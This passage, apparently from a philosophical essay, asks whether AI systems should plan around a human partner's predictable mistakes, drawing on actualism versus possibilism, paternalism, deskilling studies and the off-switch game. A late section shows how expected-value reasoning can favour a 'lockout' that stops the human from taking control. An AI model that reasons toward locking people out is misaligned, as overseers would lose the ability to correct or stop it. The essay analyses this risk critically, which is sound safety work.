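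The order of burden can change with the task, since a stop that blocks an ambulance may be worse than any detour. Reliability also matters. The three least burdensome measures all need notice, and none can give the partner a skill in a few seconds. Steering away is necessary when the system cannot stop safely and either a handover may come suddenly or the partner could not cope even if well prepared.

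The feverish guide is in that situation. A warning would only frighten the novice. Explaining how to call the rescue service would help a good deal in fine weather, but it would not teach the novice to climb down. Letting the novice lead from the start would make matters worse. Stopping on the ridge might be tolerable on a warm afternoon, but on the Grossglockner, at night in January and in strong wind, it killed the woman. The judge thought she would almost certainly have survived if the man had turned back or made an emergency call earlier.

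A system can often meet the duty by choosing a course where less demanding measures still work. A car that may have to hand over control can take a road with a hard shoulder instead of a long, narrow bridge. The guide might reasonably choose the ridge if it had a phone signal throughout and an easy way down every few hundred metres.

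## Planning for what the partner will do or for what the partner could do

The argument for steering away treats the partner's mistakes as fixed. It counts the novice's likely fall as a drawback of the ridge, like loose rock, even though the novice could in principle get down safely. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether such predicted failures affect what anyone ought to do. Most of their examples concern people who can predict their own failures.

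### Professor Procrastinate

A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper that the student will soon present as a job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will ask someone else and get mediocre comments and a second-rate offer. If she agrees and writes nothing, the student will get no offer at all. She is able to write the comments, but if she agreed, she would keep putting them off and never write them.

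According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), Holly Goldman, who later published as Holly Smith, introduced this case in 1978. It became the standard example in the debate, often in a version where the professor must decide whether to review a book.

Actualists think she should decline. They compare what would happen if she agreed with what would happen if she declined, and a second-rate offer is better than none. Possibilists think she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of actions she can perform over the rest of her life. Both sides accept that she could write the comments and that she would not. They disagree about which of these facts determines what she ought to do now.

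### What each side has to accept

The strongest argument against possibilism is that acting on it can lead to the worst result. If the professor takes the first step that possibilists think she ought to take, the student gets no job. Woodard's *What's wrong with possibilism* describes a case with much higher stakes, in which a man could help at a charity event but would not turn up, and his absence would destroy the charity and cause enormous harm. Possibilists have to hold that he ought to accept the invitation however great the harm would be.

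Goldman (1976), in *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection*, adds that, for consistency, we should take our own future failings as given when we plan, as we already do with other people's. For example, a lecturer does not leave confidential records lying around the office if she expects that students would read them. Goldman thinks the two cases are alike because we do not directly control our own future actions either. We can decide today what to do next week, but we may change our minds before then.

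Possibilists reply that the professor has an unconditional duty to agree and write the comments, and a conditional duty to decline given that she will not write them. They can therefore explain why declining seems sensible while still holding that she does something wrong by declining. Zimmerman (1996), in *Actualism and possibilism*, applies the possibilist view to Rick, a reviewer who could submit a review on time but would not. On this view, Rick ought to agree to do the review, whether he would fail through laziness or because he has taken on too much other work.

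A different problem with actualism is that it seems to excuse people from duties because of their own vices. A conscientious colleague with the same abilities would have a duty to help the student, and the professor escapes it only because she is unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody, but a simple version of actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today, because otherwise he would kill ten.

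Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter tried to avoid this problem in "Oughts, Options, and Actualism" (1986) by arguing that the answer depends on which options we compare. If the professor is choosing between agreeing and declining, she ought to decline. If she is choosing between whole courses of action, she ought to agree and write. She cannot do both, but she can still avoid doing anything wrong, because if she agreed and wrote the comments, it would no longer be true that she would fail to write them, and so she would have had no duty to decline. Jackson and Pargetter have to give up the seemingly obvious principle that someone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them.

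Possibilism can also be too lenient. Suppose Andy could give money to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer, but he would give only if he read Singer. Possibilists have to allow him to play video games, since he could still give the money afterwards. So possibilists require people to act well later without always requiring them to make it likely that they will.

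### When the failure is only probable

In *Probabilism* (2023), Yishai Cohen and Travis Timmerman argue that people's judgements about such cases depend on the stakes. In their example, a doctor called Stella can give a patient two injections. Giving both would cure him (valued at +10), giving only the first would harm him (−10), and giving neither would leave him ill (0). Stella would give the first but not the second.

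If the first injection alone would kill the patient, it seems clear that she should give neither. But if he will die tomorrow anyway unless he gets both, it seems that she should start. Simple actualism implies that she should not start in either variant, while possibilism implies that she should start in both.

Cohen and Timmerman think that a free choice has only a probability before someone makes it, so there is no fact yet about what Stella would do. Planners can use probabilities without accepting this view of free will. If q is the chance that Stella gives the second injection, starting the treatment has an expected value of

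10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

which is better than doing nothing if q is above one half. More generally, if success would gain G compared with the safe option and failure would lose L, starting is worthwhile when

q > L / (G + L)

When failure would kill a patient who is otherwise only ill, L is large and Stella should be nearly certain of herself before she starts. When the patient is about to die anyway, L is small and a modest chance is enough. The calculation still depends on how Stella is likely to act, as actualists think it should, but it gives the possibilists' answer when there is little to lose. The doctor with the unfamiliar treatment in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's example had the same problem, with a required probability of 95%.

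### What a person can make sure of now

Some philosophers take a middle position, in which people's duties depend on what they can make sure of now. Goldman revised her earlier view in this direction in 1978, proposing that someone is now able to do a thing later, in the sense that matters for duty, only if they would do it if they now wanted to. Douglas Portmore has developed a related view called "securitism", named for the actions a person can now secure.

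On this view, it matters why the professor would fail. If she is inclined to agree without meaning to write anything, but a firm decision today would be enough to get the comments written, she ought to make that decision and agree. If she would put the work off no matter what she decided today, she ought to decline. Under simple actualism, she ought to decline in both cases, which lets her use her present bad intentions as an excuse.

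Another of Goldman's examples shows why present choices should be treated differently from future ones. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck and is about to change lanes illegally without accelerating. Given that she is going to change lanes, she should accelerate, because that would disrupt traffic less, and given that she is not going to accelerate, she should stay in her lane. Each piece of advice wrongly takes as given something that is still up to her, and if she follows both, she will accelerate into the back of the truck.

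Critics object that securitism still excuses people with bad habits that no decision today could overcome. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, favour a hybrid view instead. Timmerman explains elsewhere that a practical "ought" can allow for a person's shortcomings and recommend a wrong act now to prevent a worse one later. The person's weakness changes which plan is best, but the act is still morally wrong and the duty remains.

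### When someone else makes the later choice

Possibilists and actualists disagree much less if an AI system and its partner are two separate parties. Woodard points out that possibilists set aside what a person would do only when the future actions are that person's own. When the outcome depends on someone else, they too consider what that other person would do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Zimmerman's reason is that duties depend on what one can control. The system cannot make the partner's later choice, so both possibilists and actualists would have it plan around the partner's likely mistakes.

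Both sides also agree about advice. Suppose the professor asks a friend whether to take on the student's paper, and the friend knows that nothing will get her to write the comments. Even a possibilist can hold that the friend should tell her to decline, because that is the best outcome the friend can bring about. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, gives the example of a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right.

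What another person could do may still deserve some weight. In *What Pedro Could Do*, Woodard discusses Bernard Williams's story of Jim, who must decide whether to shoot an innocent hostage. If he refuses, Pedro will shoot that hostage and nineteen others. Woodard thinks Jim has a strong reason to shoot, because it would save nineteen lives, but also a reason to refuse, because refusing is part of the best thing he and Pedro could do together, which is to shoot nobody. If the threat to the hostages came from a runaway trolley rather than from Pedro, Jim would not have this second reason, because a trolley cannot choose to stop.

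Woodard does not conclude that Jim may ignore what Pedro will do. It might be better if everyone in Britain drove on the right, but it would be reckless for one driver to switch alone. So what others could do can count as a reason without outweighing what they will do.

Donald Regan's theory is more restrictive. As *Co-operative Utilitarianism* explains, he thinks people should first identify those who are willing and able to cooperate, then play their part in the best joint plan, taking everyone else's behaviour as given. An AI system's partner is usually willing to cooperate, but in most of the cases in the earlier sections, it was unclear whether the partner was able to.

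### Lack of skill and lack of care

Whether a partner "could" have done better depends on what we imagine being different. In Woodard's sense, someone could do something if they would do it given the will to. A driver looking at a phone could therefore take the next bend safely, but the club player could not find the engine's quiet king move, because wanting to win more would not help. For a partner who is already trying hard, what they could do and what they would do are nearly the same, so the dispute between actualists and possibilists makes little difference if possibilists use "could" in Woodard's sense.

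Philosophers in the original debate often use a wider sense. Goldman's 1976 paper describes a faculty member, also called Jones, who could go to her office, attend a meeting and cast a useful vote. But nobody has told her what the meeting is about, so she would talk to a student instead. She would wrongly think he was feigning psychological problems and discourage him from seeking help, and he would later have a breakdown. Goldman concludes that Jones ought to stay at home. Another of her examples is a lazy person who could be an excellent placement officer, finding jobs for graduate students, but would neglect the work. Goldman concludes that this person should leave the job to someone more reliable.

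A planner has reason to treat both failures as likely, but they need different remedies. Jones would do much better if somebody phoned to tell her about the meeting and the student's condition, so an adviser who knew all this and only told her to stay at home would have missed an easy chance to help. The lazy placement officer already has the information, and explaining it again would probably change nothing.

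An AI system that could explain something but does not is in a similar position to the driver in the tunnel. It takes its partner's failure as given, even though that failure depends partly on its own silence. The system should therefore estimate a separate takeover value for each thing it could say. If it considers only the route and not the briefing, it may avoid a position that a short explanation would have made safe. Actualists can accept this too, since taking a route and explaining it is a different option from taking it in silence.

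Explanation can sometimes make up for a partner's lack of skill. If the chess rules allowed consultation, the engine could tell the club player which king move to play, and the rook sacrifice might be safe. This works only when the right action is short and easy to predict.

A partner's lack of skill can be hard to tell from a lack of care. Rick the reviewer might be lazy or overworked, and the missed deadline would look the same. The difference is less clear still with automated systems because, as Bainbridge argued, even motivated people cannot keep watch for long. If half an hour of uneventful automated driving would make most people inattentive, it is misleading to call those drivers careless, because the system has helped make them less able to respond.

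### The two routes under each view

The same difference appears in the mathematics of planning. The takeover value, T(s), averages over the actions that the partner would take. A planner that counts on the best available follow-up replaces that average with a maximum:

F(s) = maxₐ F(s′)

Planning on T is actualist about the partner, and planning on F is possibilist. F can never be lower than T, and the gap between them is the value lost to the partner's expected mistakes. In the team games, Leela ignored its partner and in effect used F, evaluating positions as if its own side would keep playing well. The look-ahead agent used a version of T, and its team won.

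In the two-route example, route A is better if the system keeps control, and route B is better if its actual partner takes over. Suppose a partner who made no mistakes would do as well as the system on either route, but the actual partner, if fully attentive, would succeed 80% of the time on A and 90% on B. The system can then plan in three ways.

| The system plans on | Success after a handover on A | Success after a handover on B | Chooses B if the handover probability is above | Actual success when it is 0.20 |
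|---|---|---|---|---|
| What this partner would do | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.914, by route B |
| What this partner would do if attentive | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.864, by route A |
| The best available follow-up | 0.98 | 0.93 | Never | 0.864, by route A |

A system that assumes the best available follow-up will take route A even if a handover is certain. Its estimated chance of success is then 98%, but its actual chance is 40%. It would be unfair to blame a partner who lacked the skill to do better, and even if every failure were the partner's fault, there would still be many more failures than necessary.

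Planning on an attentive partner is easier to defend, because it requires only what the partner is able to do. With an attentive partner and a handover probability of 0.20, route A would succeed 94.4% of the time and route B 92.4%. But this partner is not attentive, so choosing A leads to five more failures in every hundred runs than choosing B. The makers have to accept those failures to hold the partner to a reasonable standard.

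A system that plans for what its partner would do avoids positions the partner would handle badly, but it gives up the better route even though the partner could have made it the right choice by paying attention. The more careless the partner is, the more the system has to give up. For example, if the partner's chance of success on route A fell from 0.40 to 0.10, the system would have to switch to route B at a handover probability of about 0.06 instead of 0.10.

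### Who should bear the cost of carelessness

Planning for what a partner will do, rather than what the partner could do, can be plainly unfair between two people. A nurse might stay an hour late every evening because the colleague on the next shift never reads the notes properly. The nurse has good reason to complain about the extra work this carelessness causes. But a patient who might get the wrong drug still has a claim to protection, so the nurse may have to keep staying late until someone makes the colleague read the notes.

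An AI system loses nothing itself by being cautious, so the unfairness depends on which people its caution affects. If a car takes a route that is ten minutes longer because its driver ignores alerts, and the driver is alone, only the careless person is delayed, which is hardly unfair to anyone else. The objection is stronger if the maker sends every car the long way. If one driver in five ignores alerts, 80 of every 100 drivers are attentive but still lose ten minutes because of the other 20. It would be fairer to check whether each driver responds to an early alert and take the longer route only if the driver doesn't, provided the check is reliable enough.

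Whether the partner fails through carelessness or lack of skill matters least when the failure would hurt a third person. A pedestrian at the bend is in the same danger whether the driver is unskilled or looking at a phone, and has done nothing to deserve less protection in either case, so the system should plan for what the driver would actually do. If the partner would lose only a friendly game or a little of their own time, it is more reasonable for the system to plan for an attentive partner and let a careless one bear the result.

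Planning around carelessness may also encourage it. A driver who dislikes taking the wheel could learn to ignore alerts so that the car chooses roads without handovers. In a small way, this driver would be doing what Pedro does to Jim, using a predictable bad response to limit someone else's choices. An actualist planner should account for this, because the partner's future behaviour is one consequence of the planner's policy. If ignoring alerts reliably led to a slower journey, the driver would have less reason to do it.

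The driver also still has a duty to pay attention. Possibilists are right that being unreliable does not release people from their duties, and actualists can agree that others should prepare for them to fail. A driver who keeps looking at a phone during an alert ought to have put it down, even if the car had already taken the longer road in case the driver didn't respond.

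## Objections from respect, consent and learning

A car that takes a longer road because its driver ignores alerts may have the best plan for that driver, but the driver may still have good reason to complain. The plan treats the driver as another possible source of failure. The car also changes the route without asking, and a driver who never takes over at a difficult spot gets no practice at it.

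### Treating a partner as a hazard

In *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture on whether determinism should make us give up blame, P. F. Strawson (1962) contrasts two attitudes towards other people. In the participant attitude, we respond to people's good or ill will with gratitude, resentment or forgiveness. In the objective attitude, we see a person as someone to manage, cure or train, and perhaps to take "precautionary account" of. He thinks we can talk and even negotiate with someone we see wholly in this way, but we cannot reason with them.

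A partner model seems to fit the second description, since a planner treats a 60% chance that the novice falls off the ridge as the same kind of quantity as a 60% chance that a ledge gives way.

But we can predict that someone will fail and still see them as a responsible adult. Strawson distinguishes two kinds of excuse. If we say that someone "hadn't realized" or had no alternative, we excuse one injury and still treat them as fully responsible. The other kind, such as "He's only a child", suspends our ordinary attitudes towards the person. Most predictions in the earlier examples resemble the first kind. The club player will miss the quiet king move because hardly any human would find it, and a driver with three seconds before a bend will brake late because three seconds is too short. In the study of chess blunders, the difficulty of the position predicted mistakes much better than the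 player's rating did.

Strawson also allows that we can look at normal adults objectively "as an aid to policy", though he thinks we cannot keep this up for long. *The Objective Attitude*, a later paper, goes further, arguing that the objective attitude is compatible with parts of some attitudes commonly thought to conflict with it. That seems right for planning. A doctor can care about a patient and also estimate how likely the patient is to forget a pill, and a car's designers can care about its drivers and also estimate how likely they are to make a mistake.

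Predictions about a particular person are more troubling, and some philosophers think such predictions can wrong that person even when the evidence supports them. Rima Basu, for example, has argued that a waiter wrongs a diner by expecting a bad tip because of the diner's race, even if statistics support the expectation. Drivers over 70 could make a similar complaint about a car that chose the slow road for all of them. Its makers could instead base the prediction on how each driver has responded to earlier alerts. This may also work better, since models of individual players worked better than generic ones in the chess experiments. But the car would then have to monitor its driver more closely, and some drivers would mind that more than taking the slow road.

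Drivers should also be able to prove a prediction wrong. If a driver says "I'm awake now, I'll take the next bend", the car should not silently keep its old estimate of the driver's alertness. A human colleague would at least treat the statement as evidence, and a car could too, for example by giving a test alert and raising its estimate if the driver responds quickly.

Good human partners plan around each other's mistakes without giving offence. Hikaru Nakamura does this when he picks worse moves that suit a weaker teammate, and Hamade and colleagues compare their engines to coaches who adapt to their students. A doubles player who covers a partner's weak backhand will probably be thanked, and gratitude is one of Strawson's participant attitudes. Ignoring a partner's limits can be more insulting than planning around them. Strawson stresses how much we mind other people's indifference, and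 a guide would be showing indifference if they never considered how a novice would get off the ridge alone.

Planning around someone's mistakes is not disrespectful in itself. But Nakamura's teammate hears which piece Nakamura names, can guess why, and can ask for sharper positions in the next game, while a driver whose car takes another road without notice can't do any of this.

### Whether steering away is paternalism

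In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), Gerald Dworkin proposes three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing Z if:

1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. Y has not consented.
3. X's only reason is the belief that Z will make Y better off or promote Y's interests, values or good.

X can be the AI system's maker, so we don't need to decide whether the system itself has beliefs. Hidden steering usually meets the second condition, lack of consent, because, as Dworkin points out, a person who is unaware of what is happening neither consents nor refuses.

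The first condition is harder to apply. Dworkin describes a woman who hides her sleeping pills so that her potentially suicidal husband cannot take them, and he leaves open whether she limits her husband's liberty or autonomy. Steering away is similar because it forbids nothing and only puts an option out of reach. But Dworkin counts withholding information that a person has a right to as a clear case of interference. So a car seems to meet the condition if it shows only the slow road to a driver who asked for the fastest one, but not if it merely changes lanes early. Hidden steering more easily meets the broader definition in *Internal and External Paternalism*, which also covers interference with a person's decision-making.

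If the system and its partner share a goal, the third condition usually fails. The chess engine plays the duller move on its own turn so that the team will win. The club player could still object that their goals differed slightly. Some people would rather lose a brilliant game than win a dull one, and an engine built only to win would take that choice away from them.

The charge of paternalism is strongest when only the partner is at risk. Suppose a driver is alone on an empty mountain road, and the car makes a hidden ten-minute detour purely for the driver's safety. Whether this is justified depends on what the driver wants. A weak paternalist, in Dworkin's sense, would interfere only with means that are likely to defeat a person's own ends. Weak paternalists could accept the detour for a driver who mainly wants to get home safely and doesn't know about the difficult handover ahead. Only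 a strong paternalist, willing to override a person's ends, would impose it on someone who knows about the bends and wants to drive them for pleasure.

Often the car could ask the driver. John Stuart Mill describes a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. Under soft paternalism, we may stop him long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, but if he knows and still wants to cross, we must let him. A car could likewise plan to avoid the mountain road, tell the driver why and follow the driver's answer. If there were no time to ask, it could take the easier road and explain afterwards.

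When the detour protects pedestrians, the third condition fails because the driver's own good is not the only reason for the detour. But makers could use pedestrians as a pretext. They can check for this by leaving the driver's safety out of the calculation and seeing whether the detour is still worthwhile. Suppose the inconvenience to the driver counts as 10, and the risk avoided counts, on the same scale, as 20 for the driver and 12 for pedestrians. The pedestrians' 12 outweighs the inconvenience, so their safety alone justifies the detour. If their figure were only 4, the detour would be justified only by counting the driver's own safety, and a driver willing to take that risk could fairly complain.

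Dworkin calls paternalism "impure" when it restricts more people than it protects. If a maker sends every car on a longer route to protect the one driver in five who ignores alerts, it also restricts the other four.

### Hidden steering, disclosed steering and a setting

A maker cannot avoid influencing which positions its users reach, because every route leads to some positions and away from others. The behavioural economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein make a similar point in defence of "nudges", which change how choices are presented without ruling any out. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, so it may as well be the healthy food. Hamade and colleagues say that the strong player in hand and brain "nudges" the weak one, but this is more than a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense, because when the strong player names a knight, the weak one cannot move any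 other piece. Steering away from positions can also rule out choices, since a driver already on the valley road can no longer choose the pass.

Defenders of nudging reject methods, such as subliminal messages, that are not transparent and would stop working if the people using them advocated them openly. Steering away from positions the human cannot handle mostly passes this test. The feverish guide's path is just as safe if the novice knows why the guide chose it. Since being open about the steering takes away so little of its benefit, makers need a special reason to hide it.

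| Arrangement | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden steering | Needs none of the partner's attention | The partner cannot object, correct a wrong prediction or choose to practise |
| Disclosed steering | The partner can object in time | Takes attention, and frequent notices may teach the partner to ignore them |
| The partner sets the difficulty | The partner consents before the task begins | The partner may misjudge their own skill or accept a risk that falls on others |

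Telling the driver about every choice would be a nuisance. About seven in ten warnings in the earlier example were false, and a driver who got a notice each time would soon learn that most were. It would probably be enough to give one general explanation when the driver first uses the car, and a specific notice only when a detour adds more than a few minutes.

A difficulty setting needs to describe the risk, because a driver who chooses "sporty" has agreed to very little. In the two-route example, the partner would succeed after a handover 40% of the time on route A and 85% on route B. A partner who wants at least an 80% chance of success after a handover would get route B, and one who accepts 40% in exchange for better results when there is no handover could have route A. The setting should cover only risks that the partner is entitled to accept, so a driver could choose 40% on an empty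 mountain road but not beside a school.

The setting also lets people choose difficult positions because they want to learn, which hidden steering would prevent without their knowing it.

### Skills that people lose or never gain

Steering away could worsen the loss of skill that Bainbridge warned of, because it removes the hardest positions first. Suppose a system avoids every position with a takeover value below 0.80, and lack of practice lowers all its partner's takeover values by 0.10. Positions that started between 0.80 and 0.90, including route B, are now below the limit. The system avoids those too, so its partner gets even less practice.

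The best available evidence is indirect, because it comes from people who had AI help with hard problems, not people whom an AI system kept away from such problems. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised experiment run through a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. The 52 participants, most of them professional or freelance programmers, had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

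The group with the assistant scored 17% lower on the quiz and was not significantly faster on average, although all its members finished both tasks and four of the 26 people in the other group did not. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a programmer most needs when taking over faulty code. The typical participant encountered one error with the assistant and three without it. Shen and Tamkin attribute much of the difference in learning to working through those errors, so the study is relevant to a system that helps its partner avoid difficulties.

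Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny and their members chose their own approach, so the more capable programmers may have asked better questions. The experiment also lasted only about an hour and tested a new skill, so it cannot show whether experienced people lose skills over months.

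*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a sudden handover. Participants solved fraction problems with an AI assistant, which the researchers then removed without warning. In the first experiment, they solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, which probably exaggerated the gap because weak participants could use the assistant's answers to avoid exclusion.

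A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand without AI. Among the 585 people analyzed, the gap shrank to 71% against 77% but remained statistically significant. The assistant's users also skipped more problems (10% against 7%), though that difference could be due to chance. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Again, people chose how to use the assistant, so this does not show that asking for hints caused the better result.

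This is good evidence that about ten minutes of help can lower performance straight after the help stops. The drop may reflect a lack of warm-up or motivation more than a loss of skill, especially since the participants' pay did not depend on their answers. The distinction matters less for a handover, because the partner has to perform at that moment.

### What happened to doctors' detection rates

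In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool to mark possible polyps on the screen during bowel examinations. The tool was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

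A drop of six percentage points would be serious, but the study was not randomised. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They carried out nearly twice as many examinations in the second period. Even with the tool switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but unmeasured changes in patients or workload could explain part of it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such deskilling only in this study and calls it an early signal.

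A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find a lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with a similar tool, and measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
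|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their apparent lasting gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctors had carried out the examinations. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. A moderate loss is still possible, since the margin of error for the experienced group allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last period, and all of them had gained many months of experience by then.

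The two results may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the tool on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. A decline in attention might disappear once people know that the help is gone for good. That would be little help to a driver whose car only occasionally hands over control, because the driver, like the Polish doctors, still has help at other times.

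Learning with AI may even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with a polyp detector did better on quality measures in later examinations, but they evaluated only six doctors. A polyp detector shows its user what to look for in a real examination. An AI that steers away from positions its partner cannot handle gives the partner no such example, so it seems more likely to hold back learning than any of these tools.

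### Practising where failure is cheap

A short-run gain may become a long-run loss, as this example with invented figures shows. Suppose a driver would face 100 hard handovers a year. The car can steer away from 80, but roadworks and sensor faults make the other 20 unavoidable. At first the driver fails 20% of the handovers they face. If they face all 100 each year, they learn from them, and the failure rate falls to 12%, then 8%, and then stays at 5%. If the car steers away from 80, the rate rises by five percentage points each year and reaches 40% in the fifth. The table also includes a driver whose car steers away but who practises in a simulator and improves as fast as the driver who faces all 100.

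| Year | Failures without steering away | Failures with steering away | Failures with steering away and a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 10 |

Steering away without practice leads to 20 fewer failures over five years than not steering, but by the fourth year it leads to more failures per year. If the failure rates stayed at 5% and 40% after the fifth year, the added failures would cancel out those 20 in the twelfth year.

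In the long run, steering away without practice causes more failures if

u · f₀ > f₁

where u is the share of hard handovers that the system cannot avoid, f₀ is the failure rate without enough practice and f₁ is the rate with it. Here u · f₀ is 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08, which is more than 0.05. If the car could avoid nine hard handovers in ten, the figure would be 0.04, and steering away would remain better however long it continued. The objection from learning therefore has most force when many hard handovers are unavoidable and practice would make the partner much better at them. This count treats all failures alike, though, and the handovers that a system cannot avoid may well be the most dangerous.

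The simulator does best because it lets the driver practice without risking harm. Even if it only kept the driver's failure rate at 20%, there would be four failures a year, fewer than the five an experienced driver would have if the system did not steer away.

Partners can also practise during ordinary use. A car could invite its driver to take over on a straight, dry road with little traffic, then on gentle bends. A chess engine could play the rook sacrifice in friendly games and the duller move in tournaments. Suppose a practice handover on a quiet road fails one time in five, wasting a minute each time, but reduces the chance of a later failure that would waste an hour by five percentage points. On average, the practice loses 0.2 minutes and saves three, but a planner that counts only the current trip will never offer it because the saving comes later.

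The kind of help an AI gives also affects learning. Liu and colleagues want developers to build systems that support people's long-term competence as well as finishing the task. They cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4 made high-school students worse at solving maths problems unaided, while a version designed as a tutor did less harm. Some of Shen and Tamkin's participants said afterwards that they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to the library, so some people might choose a harder setting if offered one.

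Others will not want the practice. A driver who only wants to get home can reasonably refuse it if nobody else is at risk, and the car can keep taking easier roads. But an airline can make simulator sessions a condition of the job, because its passengers depend on skills that its pilots may rarely use.

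## Whether the duty would give a system a reason to keep control

A duty to protect the human partner could give a system a reason to keep control from that partner. Suppose a self-driving car is instructed only to avoid handovers that end in failure, and it predicts that its driver will fail at many of them. Refusing to hand over control would meet that instruction better than choosing roads carefully, because it would rule out failed handovers altogether.

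Two rules would meet the instruction. A *readiness rule* has the system keep the task in positions from which the person could take over at any moment, while a *lockout rule* has it keep the person from taking over. The argument for steering away supports only the readiness rule. The feverish guide owes the novice a path the novice could walk alone, and choosing the ridge but refusing to let the novice lead would not provide one. A lockout also prevents only the handovers that the person chooses, so the driver would still get the wheel on the hard road if a sensor failed there.

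### Why expected results can favour a lockout

In the two-route example, route A succeeds 98% of the time if the system continues and 40% if the partner takes over. For route B, the figures are 93% and 85%. Suppose that the partner chooses to take over in one run in five and that the system could prevent this.

| | Partner free to take over | Partner locked out | Apparent gain from the lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
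| Route A | 86.4% | 98.0% | 11.6 points |
| Route B | 91.4% | 93.0% | 1.6 points |

Route A with a lockout has the best expected result of the four, so a planner that only maximises expected results would choose it, even without a drive for power or self-preservation.

The gain from a lockout is the chance of a takeover multiplied by the difference between the continuation value and the takeover value. That difference is small on route B, so steering away from positions the partner cannot handle removes most of the incentive for a lockout. Some incentive remains as long as the system does better than its partner.

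The calculation also treats takeovers as random, but people often take over because they have noticed something. Suppose that in 10% of runs the system has misunderstood what the partner wants and would certainly fail if it continued. The partner notices and takes over every time. These runs account for half of all takeovers, and the other half are unnecessary. Route A with a lockout then succeeds 88.2% of the time, while route B with a free partner succeeds 91.4% of the time. But a system that doesn't know about its misunderstandings would still calculate a 98% success rate for the lockout. With these figures, the lockout is the worse choice once such misunderstandings affect more than about 7% of runs.

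### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine has reason to let a person stop it. In its purely theoretical model, a robot with a plan can carry it out at once without consulting the person, announce it and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. Carrying out the plan has some value to the person, which may be negative, and switching off is worth zero. The robot's only goal is to benefit the person, but it is uncertain what the plan is worth. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a game in which chance sets the plan's value and only the person knows it.

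Suppose that the plan is worth either +10 or −20, and that q is the robot's estimate of the chance that it is worth +10. Acting at once has an expected value of 10q − 20(1 − q). If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

10q(1 − e) − 20(1 − q)e

| Estimated chance that the plan is good | Acting at once | Waiting, if the person never errs | Acting at once is better if the person errs more than |
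|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 33% of the time |
| 90% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 18% of the time |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 4% of the time |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0% of the time |

A person who never errs allows good plans and stops bad ones, so the robot never does worse by waiting for the person's decision than by acting without it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad. The robot has a reason to leave the off switch alone because it can learn from the person's decision. That reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain about the plan or expects the person to make more mistakes.

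Their own model of human error is more realistic, because the person errs more often when less is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows a plan worth U, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises as plans get better. C is the event that the person overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The first term is the benefit of having a person who is more likely to allow better plans, and it shrinks if the person allows good and bad plans almost equally often. The second term is the value that would be lost if the person overruled the robot at random.

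Their example of an error-prone person is a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child "a big red off switch".

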